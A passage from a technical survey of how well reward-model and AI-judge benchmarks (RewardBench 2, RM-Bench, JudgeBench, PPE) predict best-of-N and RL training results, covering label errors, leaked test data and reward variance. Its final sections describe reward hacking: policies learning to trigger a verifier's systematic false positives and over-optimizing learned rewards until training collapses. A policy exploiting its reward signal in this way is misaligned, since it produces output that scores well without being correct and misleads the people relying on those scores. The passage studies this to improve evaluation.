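These two faults affect different scores. The concise rejected response appears only in easy and normal comparisons, so if it has lost its error, some of those comparisons are meaningless. An over-shortened chosen response appears in two of the three hard comparisons for each prompt and one of the normal ones.

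Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to keep the content unchanged when it removed formatting. But humans checked the chat answers before they were shortened, so those checks couldn't catch content lost in the shortening.

Some of the apparent style bias in chat may therefore be a reasonable preference for a complete answer. The evidence from mathematics is much stronger. The flag rate there is no more than 3%, and the concise correct solutions still average 319 tokens, compared with 500 for the detailed ones. Skywork's 2024 reward model scored 28.4% on the hard mathematics comparisons, which is far too low for wrong labels to explain.

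### Leaked questions and leaked labels

A judge can also score too high because its training data contained the test. A judge that has seen a question and its solution can recognise the right answer without working it out, and one that has seen the labelled pair can pick the right response without understanding either. RM-Bench takes its prompts from public test sets, including MATH and AlpacaEval, so a judge may have seen its questions and solutions in training.

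A benchmark's labelled pairs can leak through the preference data used to train reward models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Skywork-Reward* that some prompts in their training data overlapped with RewardBench. Much of that data comes from Magpie, a method in which a language model writes both the user's request and the response. A model that had memorised public test prompts could reproduce them this way without anyone deliberately copying them.

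The Skywork team removed the overlapping data and retrained their models, and the RewardBench scores went up, so leaked prompts don't seem to have been the main reason for the original scores. On RewardBench 2, the retrained models scored 0.5 and 1.4 points lower than the originals, which could easily be chance. But a search for matching strings of words can miss paraphrases, and removing the matches can't undo the effect of choosing training data to raise a particular benchmark's score.

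Land and Bikel found a more suspicious pattern in a later Skywork model, Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B. On the flagged preference items, it agreed with the label 78% of the time, against 38% for the other reward models. A model that judged content well should usually disagree with wrong labels. The Skywork model may have trained on the benchmarks' pairs or learned the same rule of thumb that produced the labels, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. Land and Bikel can't tell which, because the training data isn't public. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) attributes the models' high scores to careful data curation. That could well explain most of the gain, because if about 10% of RewardBench 2's items are suspect, agreeing with 78% of their labels instead of 38% adds only 4 points.

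One precaution against leaked questions is to build tests from the validation splits of existing datasets, which developers usually leave out of training. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) does this and says it reduces the risk only to some extent. RewardBench 2 has a stronger safeguard because it uses prompts that were unpublished before its release. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own. They take this as a sign that some developers had fitted their models to the old benchmark. RewardBench 2's protection also weakens with time, because it has been public since June 2025.

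### Scores in the nineties

The flag rates roughly indicate the highest score that honest judging can earn. If 81% of the flags are right on each benchmark, a perfect judge would score about 93% on JudgeBench and RM-Bench and 92% on RewardBench 2 without its Ties domain. These figures may be a little low, because they don't count the times a judge would match the label by luck on matters of taste.

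The best reported JudgeBench score, 93.5%, is already at that level. A score that high shows that a judge gets nearly all the sound pairs right, which no 2024 judge came close to doing, but not whether it is better than a judge scoring 92%. RewardBench 2 has less room for improvement than it appears to, because Claude Haiku 4.5's 85.8% is 14 points below a perfect score but only about 6 below the estimated limit. Scores in the nineties are most informative where few labels are in doubt, as in RM-Bench's mathematics.

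Land and Bikel have published their list of suspect items, so developers can rescore a model without them. Doing so favours judges that resemble the strong models whose disagreement produced the list, but it can reveal a difference between models with the same overall score. Suppose two reward models both score 90% on a benchmark where 10% of the items are suspect. If one agrees with 38% of the suspect labels and the other with 78%, the first scores 95.8% on the remaining items and the second 91.3%.

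## Whether benchmark scores predict best-of-N selection and preference training

Trying out every reward model would show which one picks the best responses or trains the best policy, but this takes a lot of compute. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models to validate RewardBench 2, and each run used 16 GPUs for two days.

Researchers test whether benchmark scores can replace such runs by using several reward models in the same way and calculating the correlation, $r$, between the models' benchmark scores and the results. If $r$ is 1, results rise in a straight line with scores. If it is 0, there is no linear trend, and if it is negative, higher scores tend to go with worse results. The square of $r$ is the share of the variation in results that a straight line accounts for, which is about 30% when $r$ is 0.55.

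The papers introducing RM-Bench, RMB and RewardBench 2 all test their benchmarks this way. So does *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Half of PPE is the PPE Correctness pairs mentioned earlier, and the other half is human votes.

| Study | Reward models | Use | Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
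| Liu and colleagues, RM-Bench | 4 | PPO | Six tests in mathematics, code and safety | 0.55 |
| Frick and colleagues, headline measure | 9 | DPO | 12,190 human votes | 0.77 |
| Frick and colleagues, correctness pairs | 9 | DPO | The same votes | 0.60 |
| Zhou and colleagues, RMB | About 8 | Best-of-5 | Three tests of chat, knowledge and safety | Positive |
| Malik and colleagues, RewardBench 2 | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven tests | 0.87 |
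| Malik and colleagues, RewardBench 2 | 17 | PPO | Nine tests | 0.72 |

(The 0.60 and 0.72 are calculations from the published scores. The other figures are the teams' own.)

### RM-Bench: four reward models

Liu and colleagues used four reward models from the Tülu 2.5 series, each trained on 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset. They compared the reward models' scores in mathematics, code and safety with the results, in the same subjects, of the four policies trained with them using PPO. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for scores on the first RewardBench.

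These p-values match a sample of 12 points, presumably four reward models in three subjects. If the points were independent, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.85 for RM-Bench, and from −0.4 to 0.7 for RewardBench. The actual ranges are wider, because three points that share a reward model aren't independent. So the experiment is weak evidence that RM-Bench predicts anything, and even weaker evidence that it predicts better than RewardBench.

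Liu and colleagues also used accuracy on the hard comparisons for mathematics and safety, but on the normal ones for code. They reason that models write most code in the same format, so style should matter less there. This is reasonable, but choosing easy, normal or hard accuracy for each of three subjects gives 27 possible combinations. With so few data points, some would correlate well by luck.

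A separate comparison used the same four pairs of models to examine style. Policies paired with reward models that had higher hard accuracy in chat had Arena-Hard scores that depended less on length and formatting. This is the desired result, but it again rests on only four data points.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations: nine reward models and human voters

Frick and colleagues had people judge the trained policies. They tested nine popular reward models that had done well on RewardBench. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored all of them. For each prompt, the reward model's highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and a response from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs. For six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot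 Arena compared these policies with one another and with a few unmodified models, without knowing which was which.

The differences were small. The best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, got an Arena score of 1216 and the worst got 1172. On the usual Arena scale, a 44-point gap means the best would beat the worst in about 56% of votes. The unmodified Llama scored 1178, and four of the nine policies scored slightly below it, though within the margin of error. A developer could have trained a policy with a highly ranked reward model and gained nothing.

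The team then checked which benchmark measures had predicted this order. The correctness half of PPE has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses from one model, and the team mostly left out prompts that the model almost always got right or wrong. The other half has 16,038 pairs with votes from Chatbot Arena. Accuracy on the voted pairs predicted best, which isn't surprising, since Arena visitors also supplied the final outcome. When the team adjusted the Arena scores for length and formatting, the correlations for the voted pairs fell slightly, while those for the correctness pairs didn't change. Among the correctness subjects, mathematics was the best predictor.

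A reward model's scores in its weaker categories were slightly better predictors than its average score, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. If they are right, developers should look at the lowest domain score as well as the overall one.

These correlations are probably overstated. The team compared about 70 combinations of measure and category using only nine policies, so the strongest correlations are partly due to chance. Even if the team had tested a single combination chosen in advance, a correlation of 0.77 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. For the correctness pairs, the range includes zero.

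RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results across the nine reward models tested. All nine had high RewardBench scores, so this is weaker evidence against the benchmark than if their scores had varied widely. RewardBench might still have separated these nine from much worse reward models, which the experiment didn't include.

### Best-of-N: RMB and RewardBench 2

On Zhou and colleagues' RMB, reward models scored 17.5% lower on average on best-of-N lists than on pairs. Their scores on the lists were also more spread out, which makes the models easier to tell apart.

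To test whether this helps prediction, RMB had each reward model pick the best of five responses and scored the picks with existing tests of knowledge, chat and safety. The list format generally predicted the resulting ranking of reward models better than the pair format did, and the first RewardBench predicted it poorly. However, the leaderboard has only eight conventional reward models, and the experiment left out AI judges. GPT-4 also supplied RMB's labels, and Arena-Hard, one of the outcome tests, relies on an AI judge, so some of the agreement could come from preferences that GPT-4 and that judge share.

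RMB also shows that the model with the best overall score may be a poor choice for filtering harmful responses. Among the top ten scorers, the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, had the highest score on the helpfulness lists, 70.5%, but scored 51.8% on the harmlessness lists.

Malik and colleagues ran by far the largest experiment. An early version of Tülu 3 8B, trained to imitate example answers but not yet on preferences, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, code, factual recall and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest for each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's average RewardBench 2 score and its selected responses' average score on the seven tests was 0.87. With this many reward models, the margin of error is only about 0.05 either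 way.

The benchmark's domain scores mostly predicted the results one would expect. The mathematics score strongly predicted results in both mathematics and code. The focus and ties scores predicted results less well, probably because none of the seven tests measures those skills.

The choice of a weak model to write the responses matters, though. Malik and colleagues first tried stronger models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B. These models answered correctly so often that the reward model's choice among their responses made less difference, and even the seven tests no longer correlated well with one another. The 0.87 is therefore evidence about prompts on which a model's responses vary a lot in quality. Best-of-N is most useful on those prompts, but a developer with a strong policy should expect a less reliable prediction.

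### The same reward models in PPO

For the PPO experiment, Malik and colleagues trained the same early version of Tülu with 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tests. Before training, the policy scored 54.1. These are seven of the 17 runs:

| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Tülu | Skywork and Tülu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
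| Early Tülu | Tülu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Early Tülu | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Early Tülu | Tülu, preferences reversed | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Early Tülu | Tülu, preferences reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Early Tülu | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tülu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

RewardBench 2 identifies terrible reward models. The worst one left the policy 16 points below where it started. But among nine reward models that matched the policy and scored from about 50 to 68.5 on the benchmark, the PPO results all lay between 59.5 and 60.7. The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result in this group is −0.26, which is not evidence of a relation with only nine runs. A Tülu model trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3, so these runs may have achieved most of the improvement possible with that data.

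The team's reporting could also have narrowed the differences between reward models. They tried various settings and used the best checkpoint from each run, so a policy that improved and then got worse would be scored at its peak. A developer who has no test results for choosing a checkpoint might see larger differences.

The reward model in the last row scored highest of the 17 and was also the best at best-of-16, but in PPO it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. The other two reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct raised the policy to 55.8 and 56.4, well below what much lower-scoring Tülu-based reward models achieved. Changing the penalty for drifting from the starting policy didn't close the gap.

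This effect is surprisingly large, because Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct start from the same base model and differ only in their later training. The preference data also mattered. Two reward models built from Tülu but trained only on Skywork's data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, produced policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5.

These mismatched models make the overall correlation of 0.72 nearly meaningless. Without the three deliberately bad reward models, the correlation becomes −0.72. It turns negative because the five mismatched reward models happen to have high scores, not because high scores cause bad training. On the same 14 runs, the correlation is also about −0.72 for RM-Bench and PPE's correctness pairs, and about −0.81 for the first RewardBench.

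Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's data and training method to the developer's own model, instead of downloading the finished reward model. That seems sensible for PPO, but it isn't clear how general the family effect is. In Frick and colleagues' DPO experiment, InternLM2-7B-Reward raised the policy's Arena score by 26 points despite coming from a different family, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, from the same family as the policy, failed to improve it. One difference from PPO is that DPO used each reward model only once, to label responses that the original policy had already written.

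### Why best-of-N is easier to predict

Best-of-N selection is very close to what the benchmarks test. RewardBench 2 requires picking the best of four responses, which is much like picking the best of 16. Selection doesn't change the model that generates the responses, so a strange response that fools the reward model does harm only if the generator happens to produce it.

PPO updates the policy using the reward model's scores, so the reward model soon has to judge responses unlike any in the benchmark. An error too rare to affect the benchmark score can become common as the policy changes.

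PPO also depends on the size of the differences between rewards, which accuracy doesn't measure. If a developer doubled every score a reward model gives, its accuracy wouldn't change, and best-of-16 selection would pick the same response because it depends only on the order of the scores. But the differences between rewards would be twice as large relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so PPO could produce a different policy.

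### Agreement across prompts, and choice within one

Best-of-N is easier to predict only if the test measures the right kind of agreement. People often validate an AI judge by having it rate many responses to many prompts and correlating its ratings with reference ratings. Here is an imaginary judge that would pass this test. It rates three responses to an easy prompt and three to a hard one:

| Response | True quality | Judge's rating |
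|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, A | 90 | 80 |
| Easy prompt, B | 85 | 85 |
| Easy prompt, C | 80 | 90 |
| Hard prompt, A | 30 | 20 |
| Hard prompt, B | 25 | 25 |
| Hard prompt, C | 20 | 30 |

The correlation across all six responses is 0.96 because the judge correctly rates responses to the easy prompt much higher than responses to the hard one. But it picks the worst response to each prompt, so its choices have an average quality of 50, compared with 55 for picking at random and 60 for always picking the best. Best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt, so the judge's ability to rate easy-prompt responses above hard-prompt ones doesn't help.

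Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured a milder version of this problem. GPT-5 rated four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Landesberg's main measure is recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves:

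$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's choice} - \text{random choice}}{\text{best choice} - \text{random choice}}$$

GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, where random choice among four would manage about 25%.

Tied ratings were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different ratings, and two responses to the same prompt got the same rating 67% of the time. If a judge gives the same rating to four responses with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, the user gets one at random, with an expected quality of 0.74. On a sample of 500 prompts, averaging five ratings cut ties for first place from 99% to 29%, which is consistent with Lail and Markham's gains from averaging eight ratings. But averaging raised the share of correct choices only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the mistakes had other causes.

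Comparing two responses directly helped in one test and hurt in another. On 7,000 pairs, it raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. In a second test, with only 40 prompts, GPT-5 chose among four responses, and its recovery was 68.6% when it compared every pair and 79.8% when it rated each response separately. The gap between 79.8% and the 21.0% in the main test shows that recovery depends heavily on the prompts and reference scores, so none of these figures is a general property of GPT-5.

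JudgeBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 avoid the problem in the table because they compare only responses to the same prompt. But they can still overstate a judge's usefulness if their wrong responses are easier to reject than the ones a policy generates. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt, recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the other four apart. In another test, recovery was 86.7% on 300 RewardBench 2 prompts and 31.8% on 512 mathematics problems from PPE, where the responses are ordinary samples from one model.

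A reward model can rank language models much as people do and still fail to improve a policy trained with it. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (PPE), by Frick, Li and colleagues, reports how well each of nine reward models ranks 20 language models by their average responses to hard prompts. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking, higher than Athene-RM-70B's 0.93. But on individual pairs of responses, it agreed with the voters only 56.6% of the time, against Athene's 66.6%. It would be a good tool for building a leaderboard, but the policy it trained was no better than the original Llama. Across the nine reward models, the ability to rank language models had almost no correlation with the trained policies' results.

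### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have mostly tested new benchmarks against older ones. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used GRPO to train policies with 17 reward models. Scores on CARE, the paper's own benchmark of cultural knowledge, explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, compared with less than 10% for M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow an individual user's preferences, also reports that its scores correlate more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks.

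The papers introducing RM-Bench, PPE, RMB, CARE and Personalized RewardBench each report that their benchmark predicted outcomes better than an existing one. These findings may all be correct, because each team also chose which outcomes to predict, and a test of cultural knowledge should predict cultural skills better than a general test does. A correlation from one of these papers therefore applies mainly to developers with similar goals. A comparison of all five benchmarks on the same policies, by a team with no benchmark of its own, would be more convincing.

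*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges as the source of reward, starting with two whose benchmark scores were almost identical. On pairs from RewardBench 2, RRM-32B, which was specially trained as a judge, scored 88.5%, and Qwen3-14B, a general model, scored 87.9%. They also differed by less than a point on two other benchmarks. Each judge was then used to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

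Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the judges' reasons. On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with unsound reasons, such as preferring a kind response because it had bullet points, compared with 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's. Across what appear to be seven judges, ordinary accuracy correlated with the policies' results at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. When a verdict counted only if its reasons were also sound, the correlations rose to between 0.92 and 0.96.

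Much of that contrast depends on the one collapsed policy. For the other six judges, the published scores give correlations of about 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for accuracy with sound reasons. The second measure still looks better, but six judges are too few to be sure. It also relies on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. The family effect could also contribute, since Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy and RRM-32B comes from an older family.

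### No such test for JudgeBench

None of these studies tests whether JudgeBench scores predict best-of-N results or the quality of a trained policy. The closest substitute is the correctness half of PPE, whose pairs also consist of right and wrong responses from one model. Scores on that half have a correlation of 0.60 with the human votes, which is mildly encouraging, but this result comes from nine reward models and different questions.

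Two of those nine, Skywork's 27B and 8B reward models, also have JudgeBench scores (64.3% and 62.3%). In Frick and colleagues' experiment, the policies trained with them scored 1173 and 1176, about the same as the original Llama's 1178. Two cases can't establish a correlation, and the human voters may have cared about things other than correctness. But a developer who had picked Skywork's 27B model for its JudgeBench score would have seen no improvement over the original Llama. Extending the comparison to the other seven reward models would take little work, because their training results are already public and only their JudgeBench scores are missing.

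## Why accuracy on fixed answers can miss what happens in training

Training depends not only on whether a scorer ranks the right answer first, but also on how far apart its scores are, how it scores answers the policy has not yet written, and whether the policy can learn to trigger the scorer's errors.

### Correct rankings with tiny differences

Training encourages or discourages a response by roughly its score minus the average score for that prompt, so nearly equal scores have little effect, even if they rank the responses perfectly.

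Suppose a policy writes four responses equally often. The "flat" reward model below ranks all six pairs correctly. The "spread" model gets five right but puts C above B.

| Response | True quality | Flat score | Flat push | Spread score | Spread push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.52 | +0.015 | 0.9 | +0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.51 | +0.005 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.50 | −0.005 | 0.4 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.49 | −0.015 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

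In the simplest model of training, where each response has its own adjustable weight, true quality at first rises about 24 times as fast with the spread model, despite its error.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure the spread by reward variance, the average squared distance of a score from the policy's mean score. It is 0.000125 for the flat model and 0.095 for the spread one. They prove that the time training needs to raise the reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

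$$\text{Var}^{-1/3}$$

where Var is the variance at the start, averaged over the training prompts. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum tenfold, and actual training can be slower still.

To test this, they trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with several reward models whose scores were on the same scale. They used ArmoRM's scores as the truth, in place of human judgment. They trained five of the reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset, and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

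| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's responses only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model was perfectly accurate but raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. The negative correlation is weak evidence about ordinary reward models, because one of the few models compared was built to have high accuracy and low variance. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

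Variance also depends on the policy. A reward model can give widely different scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. This might contribute to the family effect in the RewardBench 2 experiments, where training worked poorly when the reward model was built from a different model than the policy. High variance isn't enough to make a reward model good for training, though. The least accurate of the four had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own score, but not the largest increase in the true reward.

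None of this affects best-of-N, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, however flat its scores.

### Whether GRPO removes the problem

The experiment with the squeezed model used RLOO, a method that subtracts an average from each reward but doesn't rescale the result. The full version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

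In the example above, this rescaling changes the flat model's pushes to +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and the spread model's to +1.62, −0.65, 0 and −0.97. True quality now rises about 16% faster with the flat model than with the spread model, so rescaling removes the problem in this simple case.

Scores can't guide training if every response in a group gets the same one. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations then set every response's advantage to zero. Such ties are common with verifiers, which give only 0 or 1. If a policy solves a problem half the time, a group of eight responses almost always contains both right and wrong answers. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups contain both, and the rest provide no training signal.

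*MMR1* (2025) argues that prompts with higher reward variance still guarantee a larger minimum improvement under GRPO. This fits the arithmetic above for yes-or-no rewards. The argument is weaker for small differences between scores, because a guaranteed minimum doesn't show that models actually learn more slowly from low-variance prompts.

However, rescaling enlarges meaningless differences as much as meaningful ones. In the earlier rainbow example, GRPO would turn a slight preference for "red" over other correct colours into a strong training signal.

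Razin and colleagues tried a cruder remedy, multiplying all rewards by a constant, but it didn't change the trends in their preliminary experiments. They suspect that scaling also amplifies the noise from estimating the update with a few samples. They also ran GRPO with the public reward models and say that their conclusions apply to it. A direct test would train the same policy twice with the squeezed model, once with division by the standard deviation and once without.

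### Stalling on mediocre answers

Even exact rewards can slow training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) shows that a policy can get stuck on answers that are fairly good and easy to produce. The total push on an answer depends on its advantage over the average reward and on how often the policy writes it. Suppose the best answer earns 1 and makes up 1% of responses, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and makes up 20%, and the rest earn −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the best answer has the larger advantage (1.62 against 1.42). But the policy writes the mediocre answer 20 times as often, so its total push is about 18 times as strong. Dividing both pushes by the same standard deviation doesn't change this ratio. Once the mediocre answer dominates, the average reward is close to 0.8, so the best answer has little advantage left.

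A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would avoid this trap and could train the policy faster than the true reward. Shang and colleagues call this a beneficial error. Other errors, such as misranking two responses that both score below the policy's average, are usually benign because training makes both responses less likely anyway. A benchmark counts both kinds of error as ordinary mistakes.

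They found a similar effect when they trained a small Qwen3 model with GRPO to satisfy two constraints at once. When the policy earned half a point for each constraint, it sometimes learned only the easier one, whereas rewarding it only for satisfying both could teach it both. This difference appeared in some of the cases where one constraint was much easier at the start. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work.

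Shang and colleagues then built a version of accuracy that ignores benign errors and tested it on four policies and 13 reward models. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy, but its rank correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They measured accuracy on the training prompts, using the same stand-in for the truth that they used to judge the policies, so a mismatch in prompts or standards can't explain the weak result.

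### Answers the benchmark never contained

A policy in training also moves away from the answers on which anyone tested the reward model. RLHF usually penalizes this drift with a weight $\lambda$. The policy that best balances reward $r$ against the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. Suppose one response in a thousand is bad but scores 1 point more than all the others, which score the same. A test of 350 pairs drawn from the starting policy has about an even chance of containing no such response. Best-of-16 would return one for about 1.6% of prompts. But with $\lambda = 0.1$, the formula multiplies the odds of the bad response by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and it makes up 96% of the optimal policy's output.

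Over-optimization occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising after true quality has stopped rising or begun to fall. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton for the general finding that policies eventually over-optimize learned rewards. Razin and colleagues also saw this in longer runs with their trained reward models, where the true reward levelled off sooner than when they trained on it directly, and could fall.

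In their table, the model trained only on the dataset's responses was the most accurate of the trained models on that dataset, at 76.2%, but its accuracy on the policy's own responses was only 58.7%. They report that reward models with high accuracy on the dataset but low accuracy on the policy's responses were poor at training policies and tended to cause over-optimization. Retesting a reward model on fresh responses from the policy would reveal this gap, which a fixed test can hide, but it requires new labels.

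Some AI judges become less reliable as training proceeds. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a weak judge decided which criteria in a rubric a medical answer met. Of the criteria it newly credited to the policy, the share credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. Gupta and Joshi only hypothesize that verifiers that compare an answer with a reference also decline during training, because the main evidence comes from verifiers without a reference and from settings other than training.

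### How random errors weaken the signal

Verifiers are simpler to analyze because they give only 0 or 1. Let $a$ be the false positive rate, $b$ the false negative rate and $s$ the share of right answers in a group. Suppose errors are random, so that they depend only on whether an answer is right. A right answer then earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$. The group's average reward is

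$$s(1-b) + (1-s)a = a + Js, \qquad J = 1 - a - b$$

Subtracting this average gives the expected pushes:

$$\text{right: } (1-b) - (a + Js) = J(1-s), \qquad \text{wrong: } a - (a + Js) = -Js$$

With a perfect verifier they would be $1-s$ and $-s$, so random errors multiply the whole signal by $J$.

For the two MATH-500 verifiers compared earlier, $J$ is 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.90 for the rule checker and 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.50 for the language model. If one answer in four is right, a perfect verifier gives right answers a push of +0.75 and wrong answers a push of −0.25. These shrink to +0.67 and −0.22 with the rule checker, and to +0.38 and −0.13 with the language model. Both verifiers push in the right direction, but training with the language model is about half as fast as with a perfect verifier.

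$J$ equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so plain accuracy doesn't determine it.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives the same factor for Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and points out that in ordinary GRPO the errors also change the divisor. For the language model above, the changed divisor would lower the signal in a large group from 50% of its full strength to about 44%.

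The divisor may also help explain why false positives seem to do more damage than false negatives. Gupta and Joshi report results from *Rate or Fate?*, a 2026 paper by Rad and colleagues on training models to write code. With $J$ at 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. When most answers are wrong, false positives bring the rewards closer to an even split, which raises the standard deviation (the divisor) and shrinks every push.

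### How much random error a policy can tolerate

In theory, a policy learns more slowly when $J$ is small but positive, doesn't learn at all when $J$ is zero, and gets worse when $J$ is negative. The best-known result on tolerance of wrong rewards is from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit*, a 2025 paper by Lv and colleagues. As Gupta and Joshi report, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, so that wrong answers to them earned the reward and $J$ was 0.2. Its score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. When rewards were reversed on 50% of the questions, making $J$ zero, it failed to learn.

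This result is impressive but may not generalize. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with only 30% of the questions reversed, although a $J$ of 0.4 should at worst have slowed learning. A score below 5% is also very low for Qwen2.5-7B, so part of the gain probably came from learning to present answers in the expected form.

MATH-500 is a questionable benchmark for some Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on MATH-500, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Random rewards carry no information about correctness, so the model must have improved for some other reason. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest 55% of the time, which suggests that it had seen many of the problems before. The gains from random rewards mostly disappeared on a 2025 mathematics contest.

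Tolerance also depends on how the errors are distributed. An earlier paper by Plesner and two colleagues found that reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best result within 2 points of a run without errors, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The way GRPO works may explain the gap. If all eight answers in a group are right, reversing the whole group leaves the rewards equal and has no effect. Reversing individual rewards at a 10% rate makes the rewards unequal in 57% of such groups, and GRPO then enlarges the difference to full size. These false signals cancel out on average, but they make training noisier.

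### Errors the policy can learn to cause

A policy can't learn to cause a random error. It can learn to cause one that depends on some feature of the answer.

Suppose a verifier is always correct, except that it also accepts every wrong answer with a certain irrelevant feature. At first, a quarter of the policy's answers are right and 1% have the feature. The false positive rate is then 1% and $J$ is 0.99, so the verifier looks almost perfect. But a wrong answer with the feature earns the same reward as a right answer, about 0.74 above the average. If adding the feature is easier than solving the problem, training can make it steadily more common. Once every answer has it, the verifier accepts everything and $J$ is zero. All answers then earn the same reward, so the rewards no longer move the policy back toward right answers.

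Gupta and Joshi take their clearest evidence from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, a 2026 paper in which Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in a checker for arithmetic tasks. One error reduced the policy's accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% in a clean run. Another left it stuck at 64.3%. A third worked only half the time, and the policy didn't exploit it. The damage depended on how much extra reward the wrongly rewarded feature brought and how often the policy produced it before training.

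Unplanned errors have caused collapse too, although planted errors in simple tasks might be unusually easy to exploit. In another experiment in the survey, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed with a yes-or-no AI judge. But false positives don't always cause collapse. When a policy trained on programming tasks, incomplete tests inflated its training reward by 8.4 points, but its accuracy on other tasks hardly changed. The false positives didn't become more common over 800 steps, so the policy apparently never learned to produce them.

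Wrong answer keys have an intermediate effect. They are consistent, so a policy can learn from them, but no single strategy exploits them all. Replacing correct references with a model's own wrong answers lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were wrong.

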